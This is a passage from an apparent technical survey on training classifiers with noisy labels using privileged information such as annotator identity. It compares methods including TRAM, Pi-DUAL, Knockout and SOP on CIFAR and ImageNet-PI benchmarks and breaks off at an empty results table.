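On CIFAR-10H, results fell 17 points below the early-stopped result with the error bit and 6 points below it with the original PI. The bit delays memorisation without giving the network another way to fit the wrong labels. On ImageNet-PI, results barely differed from the early-stopped ones, even without PI, which suggests that the networks had not memorised much there.

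On CIFAR-10H, the near-optimal input reached 77.4% accuracy without early stopping and 67.8% with it. The held-out set used for early stopping had only 400 images, and nearly two thirds of their labels were wrong. If the errors were evenly spread, one standard error in the measured accuracy would correspond to about 8 points of true accuracy. The lower figure is therefore probably the result of a badly chosen epoch. With correct held-out labels, TRAM also reached 77.4%.

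The no-PI head can overfit even though it cannot change the features. Collier and colleagues weighted the two heads' losses equally, reasoning that the weight only rescales a step size. In the later experiments, the weight mattered because the number of epochs was fixed. On CIFAR-10N, a smaller weight on the no-PI loss slowed that head's training enough that it fit the correct labels but not all the wrong ones.

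### Distillation and milder noise

The extra input made little difference to distillation. In most cases, a student whose teacher had PI scored within about two points of a student whose teacher had none, whichever input the teacher received. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues leave the reason open, but the loss suggests one. A teacher whose input reveals the observed label, either for every example or for the mislabelled ones, predicts "cat" for the mislabelled deer with near certainty. The student is then trained on the same wrong label it would have had without a teacher, so the extra input does not protect it from the error.

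On CIFAR-10H, distillation reached 47.9% accuracy with an ordinary teacher, 45.4% with a teacher that received the original privileged information (PI), and 44.5% with one that received the observed label. The drops were largest on ImageNet-PI, where accuracy was 50.2% with an ordinary teacher, 39.0% when the teacher received the observed label, and 27.5% when it received the near-optimal input. The last figure has a standard deviation of 22.7 points over five runs, so some runs must have failed almost completely.

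On the versions of the datasets with fewer wrong labels, the ranking of the inputs was mostly the same, but the gains from the original PI were small because there was little memorisation to prevent. On CIFAR-10H with 4.9% wrong labels, TRAM with the original PI reached 85.1% accuracy, slightly below the 85.8% from ordinary training.

The near-optimal input also clearly failed in one case, although the researchers write that all their findings hold at low noise. On the milder ImageNet-PI, TRAM reached 66.8% with this input, compared with 68.3% without PI and 69.7% with the original PI. Marginalisation reached 70.8%. Both methods train the feature extractor through a PI head, so the problem is probably TRAM's no-PI head, which has to learn from labels, almost half of which are wrong.

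### Larger extractors and larger heads

The network can fit a wrong label through either its feature extractor, which takes the photograph as input, or its PI head. The researchers enlarged one part at a time on CIFAR-10H to see how the size of each affects the shortcut.

Enlarging the feature extractor helped up to a point and then reduced test accuracy. As accuracy fell, the networks fitted more of the wrong labels through the photographs. The same happened on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. Enlarging the PI head on CIFAR-10H raised test accuracy, and the no-PI head fitted fewer wrong labels.

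A larger extractor usually absorbs more of each wrong label, and a larger PI head usually leaves less for the extractor to absorb, because adding units to a part tends to increase its gradient. When a gradient step changes the score of one example, each part of the network contributes roughly in proportion to the squared length of the score's gradient with respect to that part's weights. If this quantity is 4 for the extractor and 1 for the PI head, the extractor makes 80% of the change. If a larger head raises its own value to 4, the extractor makes only 50%.

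A large PI head is useful only if its input helps it fit individual labels. On CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, the size of the head made no consistent difference, presumably because the PI in these datasets is averaged over batches.

These results also qualify Collier and colleagues' conclusion that PI helps mainly when a network is large enough to memorise wrong labels. Both findings can be true if PI helps most with a medium-sized extractor, which is large enough to fit wrong labels but fits them less easily than the PI head does.

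### When a shortcut is harmful

Most research treats shortcuts as a defect. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Konstantinov, 2025) defines them as spurious rules that hold in the training data but fail in real use. A well-known example is that image networks often rely on local texture where people rely on shape (*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, 2026). According to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), shortcut features predict the label less well than the features people want the network to learn, but are more readily available to it.

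The mechanism is the same as when the observed label is the PI. When a network can already fit an example with one feature, the residual is small, so the other features receive little training. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation, because the most frequent features in a class reduce the gradient available for learning the rarer ones.

Strengthening one feature can make a classifier rely less on another. Take a classifier with two features that always point to the correct class, the first of size s and the second of size 1. The classifier gives each a weight and minimises the cross-entropy loss plus 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights. When s rises from 1 to 3, the second feature's contribution to the score falls from 1.06 to 0.34, although it is exactly as informative as before. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) says that one feature starves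 another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in very wide networks.

It also shows the effect on points in a plane that form two curved classes. When the classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted just enough for a straight line to separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training and the usual safeguards against overfitting did not change this.

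Gradient starvation can be useful if the network neglects features it should not learn. *Gradient Starvation* makes this point about features that would lead to overfitting. The near-optimal input produces the same effect with wrong labels, by making the network neglect the peculiarities of the mislabelled deer photograph.

Memorisation can itself act as a harmful shortcut. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) describe a classifier trained to distinguish cows from camels when 90% of the training cows stand on grass and 90% of the training camels on sand. The classifier learns the background first because it is easier to learn than the animal. This leaves large residuals on the other 10% of the images, such as camels on grass. If those images have individual peculiarities, the classifier uses these to memorise the images, the residuals vanish, and it keeps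 classifying new images by background. Without such peculiarities, it can fit the exceptions only by learning to recognise the animals, and it then generalises well. Bayat and colleagues prove both outcomes for a linear model under certain conditions on its dimensions and training set.

In their example, the exceptions have correct labels, so the classifier would have learned something useful from their residuals. A mislabelled deer is also an exception, but the classifier would learn an error from its residual. The effect of a shortcut therefore depends on whether the labels it absorbs are correct.

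Annotator identity can be a harmful shortcut if specialists label only the rare breeds in a collection, because it then identifies exactly the examples that a network needs to learn from individually. A PI head could fit these labels from the specialist's name and the class frequencies, and the extractor would learn less about rare breeds. Metadata that nearly gives away the label, such as the folder in which an annotator filed a picture, would do more damage, because using it is similar to using the observed label as an input.

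### Later results on the same datasets

*Pi-DUAL* (Wang, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with the original PI and found the same pattern. TRAM scored 64.9% on CIFAR-10H, compared with 51.1% for ordinary training, but on CIFAR-10N the two were nearly equal, at 80.5% and 80.6%. The ordinary network's score on CIFAR-10H is about four points lower than in the earlier study, so the gain there is uncertain by several points.

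Early-learning regularisation, which uses no PI and keeps predictions close to the network's early ones, reached 86.6% on CIFAR-10N, better than TRAM and marginalisation, but only 48.5% on CIFAR-10H. It relies on early predictions being right, and they may often have been wrong on CIFAR-10H, where 64.6% of the labels are wrong. Detailed PI is most valuable where methods that rely on the learning order fail.

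Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knockout*, trained a network with one head, randomly replacing the PI with a fixed placeholder during training. At test time, the network always receives the placeholder. Accuracy rose from 51.1% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10H, from 80.6% to 84.7% on CIFAR-10N and from 60.4% to 62.1% on CIFAR-100N.

The gain was again largest with detailed PI, but it was smaller than TRAM's on CIFAR-10H. This fits the shortcut account, because whenever the placeholder replaces the PI, the network has to fit wrong labels from the photograph alone. The gain on CIFAR-10N is harder to interpret because the baseline figures, including their standard deviations, are identical to those of Wang and colleagues. They may come from that study, in which case differences in the training code could explain part of the improvement.

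### Is it the information or the architecture?

Provodin and colleagues argue that TRAM's gains come from its design, because replacing the PI with zeros made no difference when they reran the sine-curve experiment. The four-input comparison is the best evidence against applying that conclusion to wrong labels in general. With nearly the same network, TRAM's accuracy ranged from 38.3% to 67.8% on CIFAR-10H and from 48.9% to 89.3% on CIFAR-10N, depending on the extra input. If the benefit came only from the additional head, accuracy would not vary this way with the input.

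CIFAR-10N also comes close to providing the missing control. TRAM had its additional head there, but its PI carried little information about individual labels, and it did no better than ordinary training. This suggests that the head alone is not enough to help.

Provodin and colleagues also suggest that PI methods look good when the ordinary network has not trained for long enough. But on CIFAR-10H, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 55.0% at the chosen epoch to 42.6% at the last one, so longer training would have widened TRAM's lead. Undertraining could still explain the results on ImageNet-PI, where the ordinary network did not lose accuracy by the last epoch.

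On CIFAR-10H, label smoothing gave about half of TRAM's improvement without PI. It moves some of the target probability from the observed label to the other classes, and it raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 55.0% to 59.9%. Combining it with TRAM gave 65.4%, hardly more than TRAM alone.

The largest differences in the comparison come from inputs that contain the observed label, which show what a shortcut can do but not what recorded PI does. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did not train TRAM with zeros in place of the PI on CIFAR-10H or ImageNet-PI, the two datasets where the original PI helped, so how much of the gain there depends on the PI's content is still unmeasured.

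## Separate networks for the true label and the noise

TRAM keeps wrong labels away from the feature extractor, but the head that makes its final predictions still trains on every observed label. Marginalisation averages over reliable and unreliable annotators alike. Pi-DUAL (Wang et al., ICML 2024) is designed to predict the true label. It has one network for the true label and another for the noise, and uses the PI to weight the two for each training example.

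### The noise model and its copy

Wang and colleagues assume that labels arise as follows:

observed label = (1 − γ(a)) f*(x) + γ(a) ε(a).

Here f*(x) is the true label, γ(a) is a switch that is either 0 or 1, and ε(a) is the wrong label that appears when the switch is 1. Both γ and ε depend only on the PI, a. An annotator who ignores the photographs fits this model well, because their switch is always 1.

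Pi-DUAL has the same structure, with a trainable network in place of each unknown function:

| Part | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction network, f | Ordinary input x | One score per class |
| Noise network, ε | PI | One score per class |
| Gate, γ | PI | A number between 0 and 1 |

The combined scores are (1 − γ(a)) f(x) + γ(a) ε(a), where f is the prediction network, ε is the noise network and γ is the gate. Training applies the softmax to these scores and lowers the cross-entropy on the observed label, which updates all three parts together. The noise network and the gate are small and share their first layer. Their input also includes a random identifier, a vector unique to each training example. At test time, only the prediction network remains.

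The prediction network therefore has a different target from TRAM's no-PI head. Suppose 60% of the labels come from an annotator who always answers "cat" and 40% from careful annotators. Most deer are then labelled "cat", and a head that learns the average label for each photograph will call them cats. Pi-DUAL can set the gate to 1 for that annotator and learn to recognise deer from the other 40%.

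Bokov and colleagues' proposed measure of the value of PI does not reward this, because it is based on the error on new labels that arise in the same way as the training labels. Most new labels for deer would also be "cat".

Pi-DUAL's loss does not guarantee that the prediction network will learn the true labels and the noise network will fit only the wrong ones. A large enough noise network could use the random identifiers to fit all the labels, including the correct ones, and leave the prediction network with nothing to learn. Wang and colleagues expect the noise network to fit only the labels that are hard to learn from x.

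When Pi-DUAL was trained with TRAM's loss, which also fits the prediction network to the observed labels, its accuracy fell from 71.3% to 61.6% on CIFAR-10H, from 84.9% to 81.6% on CIFAR-10N and from 64.2% to 59.0% on CIFAR-100N.

### One mislabelled deer

Consider a problem with two classes, deer and cat, and a photograph of a deer labelled "cat". The prediction network gives it the scores (4, 0), which means a probability of 0.98 for "deer". If the gate is 0.95 and the noise network's scores are (0, 4), the combined scores are

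0.05 × (4, 0) + 0.95 × (0, 4) = (0.2, 3.8).

The softmax turns these scores into a probability of 0.97 for "cat", so the wrong label leaves a residual of only 0.027. The prediction network receives 5% of that residual, because its scores are multiplied by 0.05. The table compares this with other cases. Its last column is the size of the residual times one minus the gate.

| Situation | Gate | Noise scores | Combined scores | Probability of "cat" | Push on the prediction scores |
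|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | none | none | (4, 0) | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Pi-DUAL, gate undecided | 0.5 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Pi-DUAL, wrong label fitted | 0.95 | (0, 4) | (0.2, 3.8) | 0.97 | 0.001 |
| Gate without a noise network | 0.95 | none | (0.2, 0) | 0.45 | 0.03 |

In the third row, the wrong label affects the prediction network over 700 times less than it would affect an ordinary network. At test time, the prediction network still gives the deer a probability of 0.98.

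The second row shows how the gate learns. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gate is the residual times (noise score − prediction score), summed over classes. For the deer labelled "cat", it is 0.88 × (0 − 4) = −3.5, so gradient descent raises the gate. For a correctly labelled deer, it is −0.12 × (0 − 4) = 0.48, so gradient descent lowers it. The gate therefore rises when the label differs from the prediction network's output. This separates wrong labels from correct ones only if the prediction network learns the correct labels first, so Pi-DUAL still depends on the usual learning order, although the PI lets it pool the evidence from all of an annotator's labels.

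The gate can also reject correct labels. For one ImageNet-PI photograph correctly labelled "crane", the gate was 0.93 and the prediction network's output was "fire truck". Wang and colleagues remark that many people might have given a similar answer. But with a gate of 0.93, the network receives only 7% of the residual from this example, so it has little chance to learn the correct label.

### A theorem about the gate

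Wang and colleagues support the design with a theorem about linear regression. Some training targets follow x·w* and the others, which stand for wrong labels, follow a·v*. All the targets also contain random noise of variance σ². For targets that follow x·w*, the theorem compares the error of ordinary least squares on x alone with that of a linear version of Pi-DUAL whose gates are fixed in advance at 0 or 1.

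Each method's error consists of bias and variance. The bias of ordinary least squares grows with the number of wrong labels, and that of Pi-DUAL grows with the number of examples that the gate assigns to the wrong part. Pi-DUAL has higher variance because it estimates w* from fewer examples. With d features, its variance is about σ²d/m if the gate assigns m examples to the prediction part, compared with σ²d/n for ordinary least squares on all n examples.

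Suppose 400 of 1,000 examples have wrong targets, which average zero and are unrelated to x. There are ten features, and the noise and x·w* each have variance 1. Ordinary least squares then shrinks the weights to about 60% of their correct size.

| Estimator | Error from bias | Error from variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.160 | 0.010 | 0.170 |
| Pi-DUAL, perfect gate | 0 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
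| Pi-DUAL, gate accepts 50 wrong labels | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Pi-DUAL, gate rejects 50 correct labels | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

With gates of 0 or 1, the squared error splits into one sum over the accepted examples, which involves only w, and another over the rejected ones, which involves only v. The prediction part is therefore ordinary least squares on the accepted examples, and the noise part doesn't affect it. The theorem shows that filtering out wrong labels helps when someone can identify most of them. It doesn't show that a network will learn such a gate, or that fitting the wrong labels elsewhere is any better than ignoring them.

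### Mistakes that depend on the image

Under Pi-DUAL's noise model, the photograph has no effect on whether a label is wrong or which wrong label it is. This assumption is false for most human errors. Chew and colleagues point to an earlier statistical model, GLAD, in which item difficulty and annotator skill interact. For example, a careful annotator may label every ship correctly and still mistake some deer for horses.

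The gate doesn't receive the image, but privileged information (PI) about individual labels partly makes up for this by indicating how difficult an example is. A long reaction time can indicate a confusing photograph, and the labelling network's confidence in ImageNet-PI depends directly on the image. The noise network has a harder task. Without the image, it can predict that a deer was mislabelled "horse" only by using PI features that happen to single out the example, such as its random identifier.

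Wang and colleagues also tried giving the noise network the image, and accuracy dropped from 71.3% to 57.8% on CIFAR-10H, from 84.9% to 82.5% on CIFAR-10N and from 64.2% to 43.6% on CIFAR-100N, where runs varied by 14 points. They attribute the drop to the network memorising wrong labels from the images. Another possible reason is that a noise network with access to the image can learn the correct labels too, which leaves less for the prediction network to learn. Either way, the assumption that labelling errors don't depend on the image is useful more because it restricts the network than because it describes annotators accurately.

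The restriction does not help if all annotators make the same mistake. If they regularly label planes above the sea as "ship", the PI for these labels looks like the PI for correct ones, so the gate has no information to separate them. Wang and colleagues did not test this case separately.

### Accuracy

The table shows test accuracy in percent at the epoch with the best accuracy on noisy held-out labels. Wang and colleagues ran all the methods themselves with the same networks and training schedules. HET, SOP and early-learning regularisation work without PI. HET models how uncertain each class score is, and SOP learns a separate noise term for every training example.

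| Method | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N | ImageNet-PI, milder | ImageNet-PI, noisier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.1 | 80.6 | 60.4 | 68.2 | 47.2 |
| Early-learning regularisation | 48.5 | 86.6 | 64.0 | not run | not run |
| SOP | 51.3 | 85.0 | 61.9 | not run | not run |
| HET | 50.8 | 81.9 | 60.8 | 69.4 | 51.9 |
| TRAM | 64.9 | 80.5 | 59.7 | 69.4 | 54.0 |
| TRAM with random identifiers | 66.8 | 83.9 | 61.1 | 69.5 | 53.8 |
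| Marginalisation | 64.0 | 82.0 | 60.0 | 70.3 | 55.3 |
| Pi-DUAL | 71.3 | 84.9 | 64.2 | 71.6 | 62.1 |

Pi-DUAL has the highest accuracy on the three datasets whose PI describes individual labels. It leads the next best method by 4.5 points on CIFAR-10H, 1.3 on the less noisy version of ImageNet-PI and 6.8 on the noisier one. On CIFAR-10N, where the PI is averaged, early-learning regularisation is 1.7 points better than Pi-DUAL and SOP is about equal to it. On CIFAR-100N, both methods do about the same as Pi-DUAL or worse.

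Pi-DUAL does not need early stopping. At the last epoch, it reached 73.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10H, where ordinary training and TRAM lose accuracy if they train to the end. On the other four datasets, its last-epoch accuracy was within 0.2 points of its early-stopped accuracy. SOP did better at the last epoch on CIFAR-10N, with 86.0% against Pi-DUAL's 84.9%.

Pi-DUAL's 20-point lead over methods without PI on CIFAR-10H depends on which methods are compared. Wang and colleagues left out those that train several networks or use several training stages, because they need more compute. In a separate test, DivideMix, which trains two networks and treats suspected wrong labels as missing, reached 71.7% on CIFAR-10H without any PI, the same as basic Pi-DUAL. An extended version of Pi-DUAL, with label smoothing and a penalty on predictions that change when the image is altered, reached 83.2%. This version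 matched the best method without PI on CIFAR-10N, at about 93%, but scored 68.0% on CIFAR-100N, below DivideMix's 71.1%.

Pi-DUAL adds little overhead. On ImageNet-PI, it has 36 million parameters, compared with 26 million for ordinary training, and each training step takes about 11% longer. SOP and early-learning regularisation would have needed more than a billion parameters on that dataset because they store values for every example and class.

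### Finding the wrong labels

A trained Pi-DUAL can be used to look for wrong labels in the training set in two ways. We can flag examples whose observed label has a low probability according to the prediction network, or examples with a high gate value. The table gives the AUROC for both approaches, and for the first approach applied to other methods.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Early-learning regularisation | TRAM with random identifiers | Pi-DUAL, prediction network | Pi-DUAL, gate |
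|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.810 | 0.745 | 0.834 | 0.954 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10N | 0.951 | 0.968 | 0.955 | 0.962 | 0.808 |
| CIFAR-100N | 0.883 | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.911 | 0.726 |
| ImageNet-PI, milder | 0.935 | not run | 0.937 | 0.953 | 0.952 |
| ImageNet-PI, noisier | 0.941 | not run | 0.959 | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The prediction network is a good detector with both detailed and averaged PI. The gate is at least as good with detailed PI but much worse with averaged PI, as expected, because averaged PI gives it little information.

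The difference is largest after memorisation. By the last epoch on CIFAR-10H, the AUROC for ordinary training had fallen to 0.558, barely better than guessing, while Pi-DUAL's prediction network reached 0.972. The prediction network fits few of the wrong labels, so its confidence stays informative.

### What the gain depends on

Provodin and colleagues attribute TRAM's gains to its design, not to the PI. Wang and colleagues tested whether the same is true of Pi-DUAL by replacing the PI of a random share of the CIFAR-10H training examples with a random annotator number and random values for the other features.

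| Share of examples with meaningless PI | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 71.3 | 66.4 | 63.9 | 52.6 | 47.2 |

With no real PI left, Pi-DUAL scored slightly below ordinary training, which reached 51.1%. The runs vary by up to four points, far less than the 24-point drop. On this dataset, the network design gives no benefit without informative PI.

On CIFAR-10H, the annotator's identity matters most. When Wang and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell to 55.9%. Removing the labelling time, the item's position in the annotator's sequence or the random identifiers did not lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, the identity added only about one point, and removing the random identifiers lowered accuracy by nearly three.

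They also removed parts of the network:

| Version | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N | ImageNet-PI, milder | ImageNet-PI, noisier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Pi-DUAL | 71.3 | 84.9 | 64.2 | 71.6 | 62.1 |
| No gate | 61.5 | 84.5 | 59.0 | 67.9 | 47.8 |
| No noise network | 59.7 | 82.4 | 59.7 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Gate mixes probabilities, not scores | 62.2 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 71.0 | 60.4 |

The full network is the best version on the CIFAR datasets, although the gate adds almost nothing on CIFAR-10N. Both parts are necessary on CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-100N, where the noise network fitted mostly wrong labels, as Wang and colleagues intended.

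### Ignoring wrong labels on ImageNet-PI

On ImageNet-PI, by contrast, removing the noise network made no difference. On the noisier version, the noise network's predictions matched 0.07% of the correct labels and 0.1% of the wrong ones, no better than the 0.1% expected from random guessing among a thousand classes. The noise network had learned nothing, yet Pi-DUAL gained 15 points over ordinary training. Removing the gate eliminated nearly all of this gain.

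The wrong labels in this case were not stored anywhere. The last row of the deer example shows that a gate can be enough without a noise network. A gate of 0.95 reduces the pull of the wrong label from 0.98 to 0.03, a factor of about 36. The label stays unexplained, but it hardly affects the prediction network. In effect, the gate weights each training example by its PI.

Ordinary training did not memorise the wrong labels on ImageNet-PI either, so Pi-DUAL's gain there cannot come from preventing memorisation. Wang and colleagues found that the ordinary network fitted fewer of the correct labels than Pi-DUAL did. This is consistent with the gradient argument, in which wrong labels cancel part of the gradient from correct ones long before a network memorises anything. With 84% of the labels wrong, the cancellation is severe, and reducing the weight of most wrong labels lets the network learn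 more from the correct ones.

Pi-DUAL's results have different explanations on the two datasets. On CIFAR-10H, the noise network fits the wrong labels so that the true-label network does not have to memorise them, as the shortcut account of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues predicts. On ImageNet-PI, the PI only helps to decide which labels to trust. Wang and colleagues did not include a simple baseline that would show how much of the ImageNet-PI gain requires Pi-DUAL, such as ordinary training with each label weighted by the labelling network's confidence and accuracy.

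### Later methods

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged information assisted learning from noisy correspondence*, use the weighting approach for data in which some paired items, such as an image and a caption, do not belong together. In a matched pair, both items should agree with the PI they share, whereas in a mismatched pair at least one probably will not. Their method combines this check with a direct comparison of the two items to set a weight for each pair, and has no network for fitting the mismatches.

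Few papers compare other methods directly with Pi-DUAL. Nguyen and colleagues cite it as a method that needs an additional part for the privileged information, but they leave it out of their accuracy table for Knockout, although both methods were tested on the same three CIFAR datasets.

Other researchers have kept the two separate routes but dropped the privileged information (PI). *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) puts two heads on one feature extractor, one for the true label and one for the observed label, and uses a small set of examples with trusted labels in place of PI.

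Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, instead use the order in which networks learn correct and wrong labels. Their method, Delora, freezes a language model's weights and adds two adapters, which are small trainable corrections to those weights. During training, the penalty on changes to the "clean" adapter grows and the penalty on changes to the "noisy" adapter shrinks. The clean adapter therefore learns mostly early in training, when networks fit correct labels, and the noisy adapter learns mostly later. Delora accepts a label if its loss is lower under the clean adapter than under the noisy one.

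Trec is a dataset of questions sorted by type. With 40% uniform noise in its labels, 99.3% of the labels that Delora accepted were correct, and it accepted 96.4% of all correct labels. The comparison method, small-loss selection, reached a precision of 60.2%. This is about what random selection would give, since 60% of the labels were correct, so small-loss selection was a weak baseline.

The clean adapter by itself reached 91.0% test accuracy, only slightly better than the 90.2% from ordinary fine-tuning and well below the 97.6% from the complete method. Most of the improvement came from a second stage, in which Delora trains a new classifier on the accepted examples and on the rejected ones after GPT-4o has relabelled them. Separating the labels by training time helped find the errors but did little to protect the clean adapter from them.

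A third method separates the labels by capacity. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) trains two adapters of different rank. The rank limits how complicated a correction an adapter can make. An adapter of rank r for a d × k weight matrix has r(d + k − r) degrees of freedom, which for a 768 × 768 matrix is about 6,100 at rank 4 and 94,000 at rank 64. If the number of wrong labels lies well between these figures, the larger adapter can memorise them and the smaller one cannot, so a label that only the larger adapter fits is probably wrong. This rule found wrong labels with an F1 of 91.1 on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. Like Delora and every other detector that relies on how hard a label is to learn, it can flag a rare but correct label as wrong, because fitting that label can also require the larger adapter. Telling the two apart requires information from outside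 the example, such as who labelled it.

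## Random identifiers, per-example parameters and reserved neurons

Many datasets don't record who labelled each example. An extra input can still help, even if it carries no information about the labels. To fit the label "cat" on a photograph of a deer, a network needs only something that distinguishes this photograph from the others. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues point out that the photograph then serves only as an identifier, and that any input that differs enough between examples could replace it. They tested this with random identifiers, which Pi-DUAL later adopted.

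### Why an identifier can be easier to use than a photograph

Suppose that 30 of 100 deer photographs are labelled "cat". The other 70 teach the network to associate the features that all deer share with "deer", so it can fit a wrong label from the photograph only by using details specific to that photograph. Each photograph's identifier goes straight into the PI head and has nothing in common with the other 99, so the correct labels hardly interfere when the head learns to connect that identifier with "cat".

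The network learns a correct label more easily from the photograph than from the identifier, because all 70 correctly labelled deer strengthen the same features, while an identifier helps with only one example. Once the network recognises deer, the residuals on these labels are small, and little remains for the identifiers to absorb. The method therefore depends on the network learning correct labels first. In a task like modular addition, where the network learned the wrong labels first, the identifiers would probably absorb correct labels too.

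The PI head also has to be large. On the CIFAR datasets, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tried identifiers of 8, 14 and 28 numbers, and heads with between 512 and 4,096 hidden units. A linear classifier with 28 inputs can fit arbitrary two-class labels on only about 56 points, and these datasets contain thousands of wrong labels, so the head needs many hidden units to tell the identifiers apart.

### TRAM with identifiers

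TRAM++ is TRAM with a random identifier added to the recorded PI. The table gives test accuracy in percent on the noisier datasets, along with the results of adding identifiers to marginalisation.

| Dataset | No PI | TRAM | TRAM++ | Marginalisation | Marginalisation with identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 55.0 | 64.9 | 66.8 | 64.0 | 68.2 |
| CIFAR-10N | 80.6 | 80.5 | 83.9 | 82.0 | 84.6 |
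| CIFAR-100N | 60.4 | 59.7 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| ImageNet-PI | 47.7 | 53.3 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 55.0 |

Identifiers helped both methods on all three CIFAR datasets but made no clear difference on ImageNet-PI, where ordinary networks memorise few wrong labels. The benefit is larger without early stopping. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, TRAM's accuracy on CIFAR-10N had dropped to 67.0% by the last epoch, while TRAM++ still reached 82.3%.

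Part of TRAM++'s gain may come from tuning. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tuned the size of its PI head and the weight on its no-PI loss, but left both at their defaults for TRAM. A smaller weight can limit memorisation by itself. It cannot explain all of the gains, though, because marginalisation has no such weight and still gained 1.9 to 4.2 points on the CIFAR datasets. Pi-DUAL's drop on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N when its identifiers are removed is cleaner evidence that identifiers help.

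Identifiers can also reduce accuracy. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues combined TRAM with HET, accuracy on CIFAR-10H was 67.7% without identifiers and 56.5% with them. They suspect that the network used the identifiers to memorise correct labels as well as wrong ones, but they do not know why this happened only with HET.

### Pi-DUAL with nothing but identifiers

Wang and colleagues removed the recorded PI from Pi-DUAL but not from TRAM++, so Pi-DUAL's noise network and gate received only the random identifiers. The last column shows how much of Pi-DUAL's full gain over ordinary training remained.

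| Dataset | Ordinary training | Pi-DUAL, identifiers only | Pi-DUAL, all PI | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 51.1 | 53.5 | 71.3 | 12% |
| CIFAR-10N | 80.6 | 83.7 | 84.9 | 72% |
| CIFAR-100N | 60.4 | 61.8 | 64.2 | 37% |
| ImageNet-PI, milder | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.6 | 6% |
| ImageNet-PI, noisier | 47.2 | 47.0 | 62.1 | none |

The gain of 2.4 points on CIFAR-10H is about as large as the variation between runs. The gain on CIFAR-10N is clearer. The PI recorded for that dataset is coarse, and random numbers alone gave Pi-DUAL nearly three quarters of the benefit.

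Random identifiers let the network fit wrong labels but do not indicate which labels are likely to be wrong. Each identifier occurs with only one label, so what the network learns about one label does not help it detect errors in others. An annotator's identity lets the gate combine evidence from many labels, which is especially important when most labels are wrong, as on CIFAR-10H and the noisier ImageNet-PI.

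The result also qualifies the argument that the gains of PI methods come from their design. Provodin and colleagues had replaced the PI with zeros, which contain no information about which labels are wrong and are the same for every example. A random identifier is also uninformative about the labels, but it differs between examples, so it can still change what the network learns.

### Parameters for every example

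Sparse over-parameterisation (SOP) gives each training example its own trainable numbers, with no extra input at all. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Training under Label Noise by Over-parameterization*, add a correction s to the network's prediction f(x) for each example and compare the sum with the observed label y:

f(x) + s ≈ y, where s = u² y − v² (1 − y).

Here u and v each contain one number per class, and the formula applies to each class separately. The correction can only raise the observed label's value and lower those of the other classes. Suppose the network gives a deer labelled "cat" a probability of 0.98 for "deer" and 0.02 for "cat". A correction of −0.98 for "deer" and +0.98 for "cat" makes the sum match the wrong label. The residual is then zero, so the network can keep predicting "deer". At test time, the correction is dropped and only f is used.

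The loss alone does not favour this solution. The network could also fit every wrong label itself and leave u and v at zero. What makes the difference is how gradient descent changes u and v. They start at random values of around 10⁻⁸, and because they enter the formula squared, the gradient for u is proportional to u itself. Growth therefore compounds. In the simplified linear model that Liu, Zhu and colleagues analyse, u after some time is

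u = γ exp(2α × accumulated residual),

where γ is the starting value and α is the step size for u and v relative to the step size for the network's weights. The accumulated residual is the gap between label and prediction, added up over training.

This makes the correction behave almost like a switch. Suppose that u starts at 10⁻⁸ and that some accumulated residual would bring it to 1. At half that residual, u² is only 10⁻⁸, and at 90% it is about 0.025. If the network fits a label quickly, the correction stays near zero. If the residual persists, as it does for a wrong label that conflicts with the shared features, the correction switches on. SOP therefore also depends on correct labels being easier to learn.

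Liu, Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the limit of tiny starting values, the linear model ends at the solution that fits all labels while minimising

½ × (sum of squared weights) + λ × (sum of the absolute corrections), with λ = −ln γ / (2α).

λ sets how heavily the model is penalised for using the corrections. Increasing α tenfold cuts the penalty for a given correction to a tenth, so the model uses the corrections more.

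A second theorem gives conditions under which the model recovers the correct weights and the errors exactly. It requires k²r < N/(4μ), where k is the number of wrong labels, N the number of examples and r the number of independent directions in which the model's predictions can vary. The number μ is at least 1 and is larger when single examples dominate some of those directions. With 50,000 examples, r = 10 and μ = 1, the theorem covers at most 35 wrong labels, whereas the experiments had up to 40,000. Deep networks can also memorise arbitrary labels through their shared weights, which a model with so few directions cannot do. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about deep networks, and the case for SOP rests mainly on experiments.

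The table shows test accuracy with a ResNet-34 under uniform noise.

| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, early-learning regularisation | CIFAR-10, SOP | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
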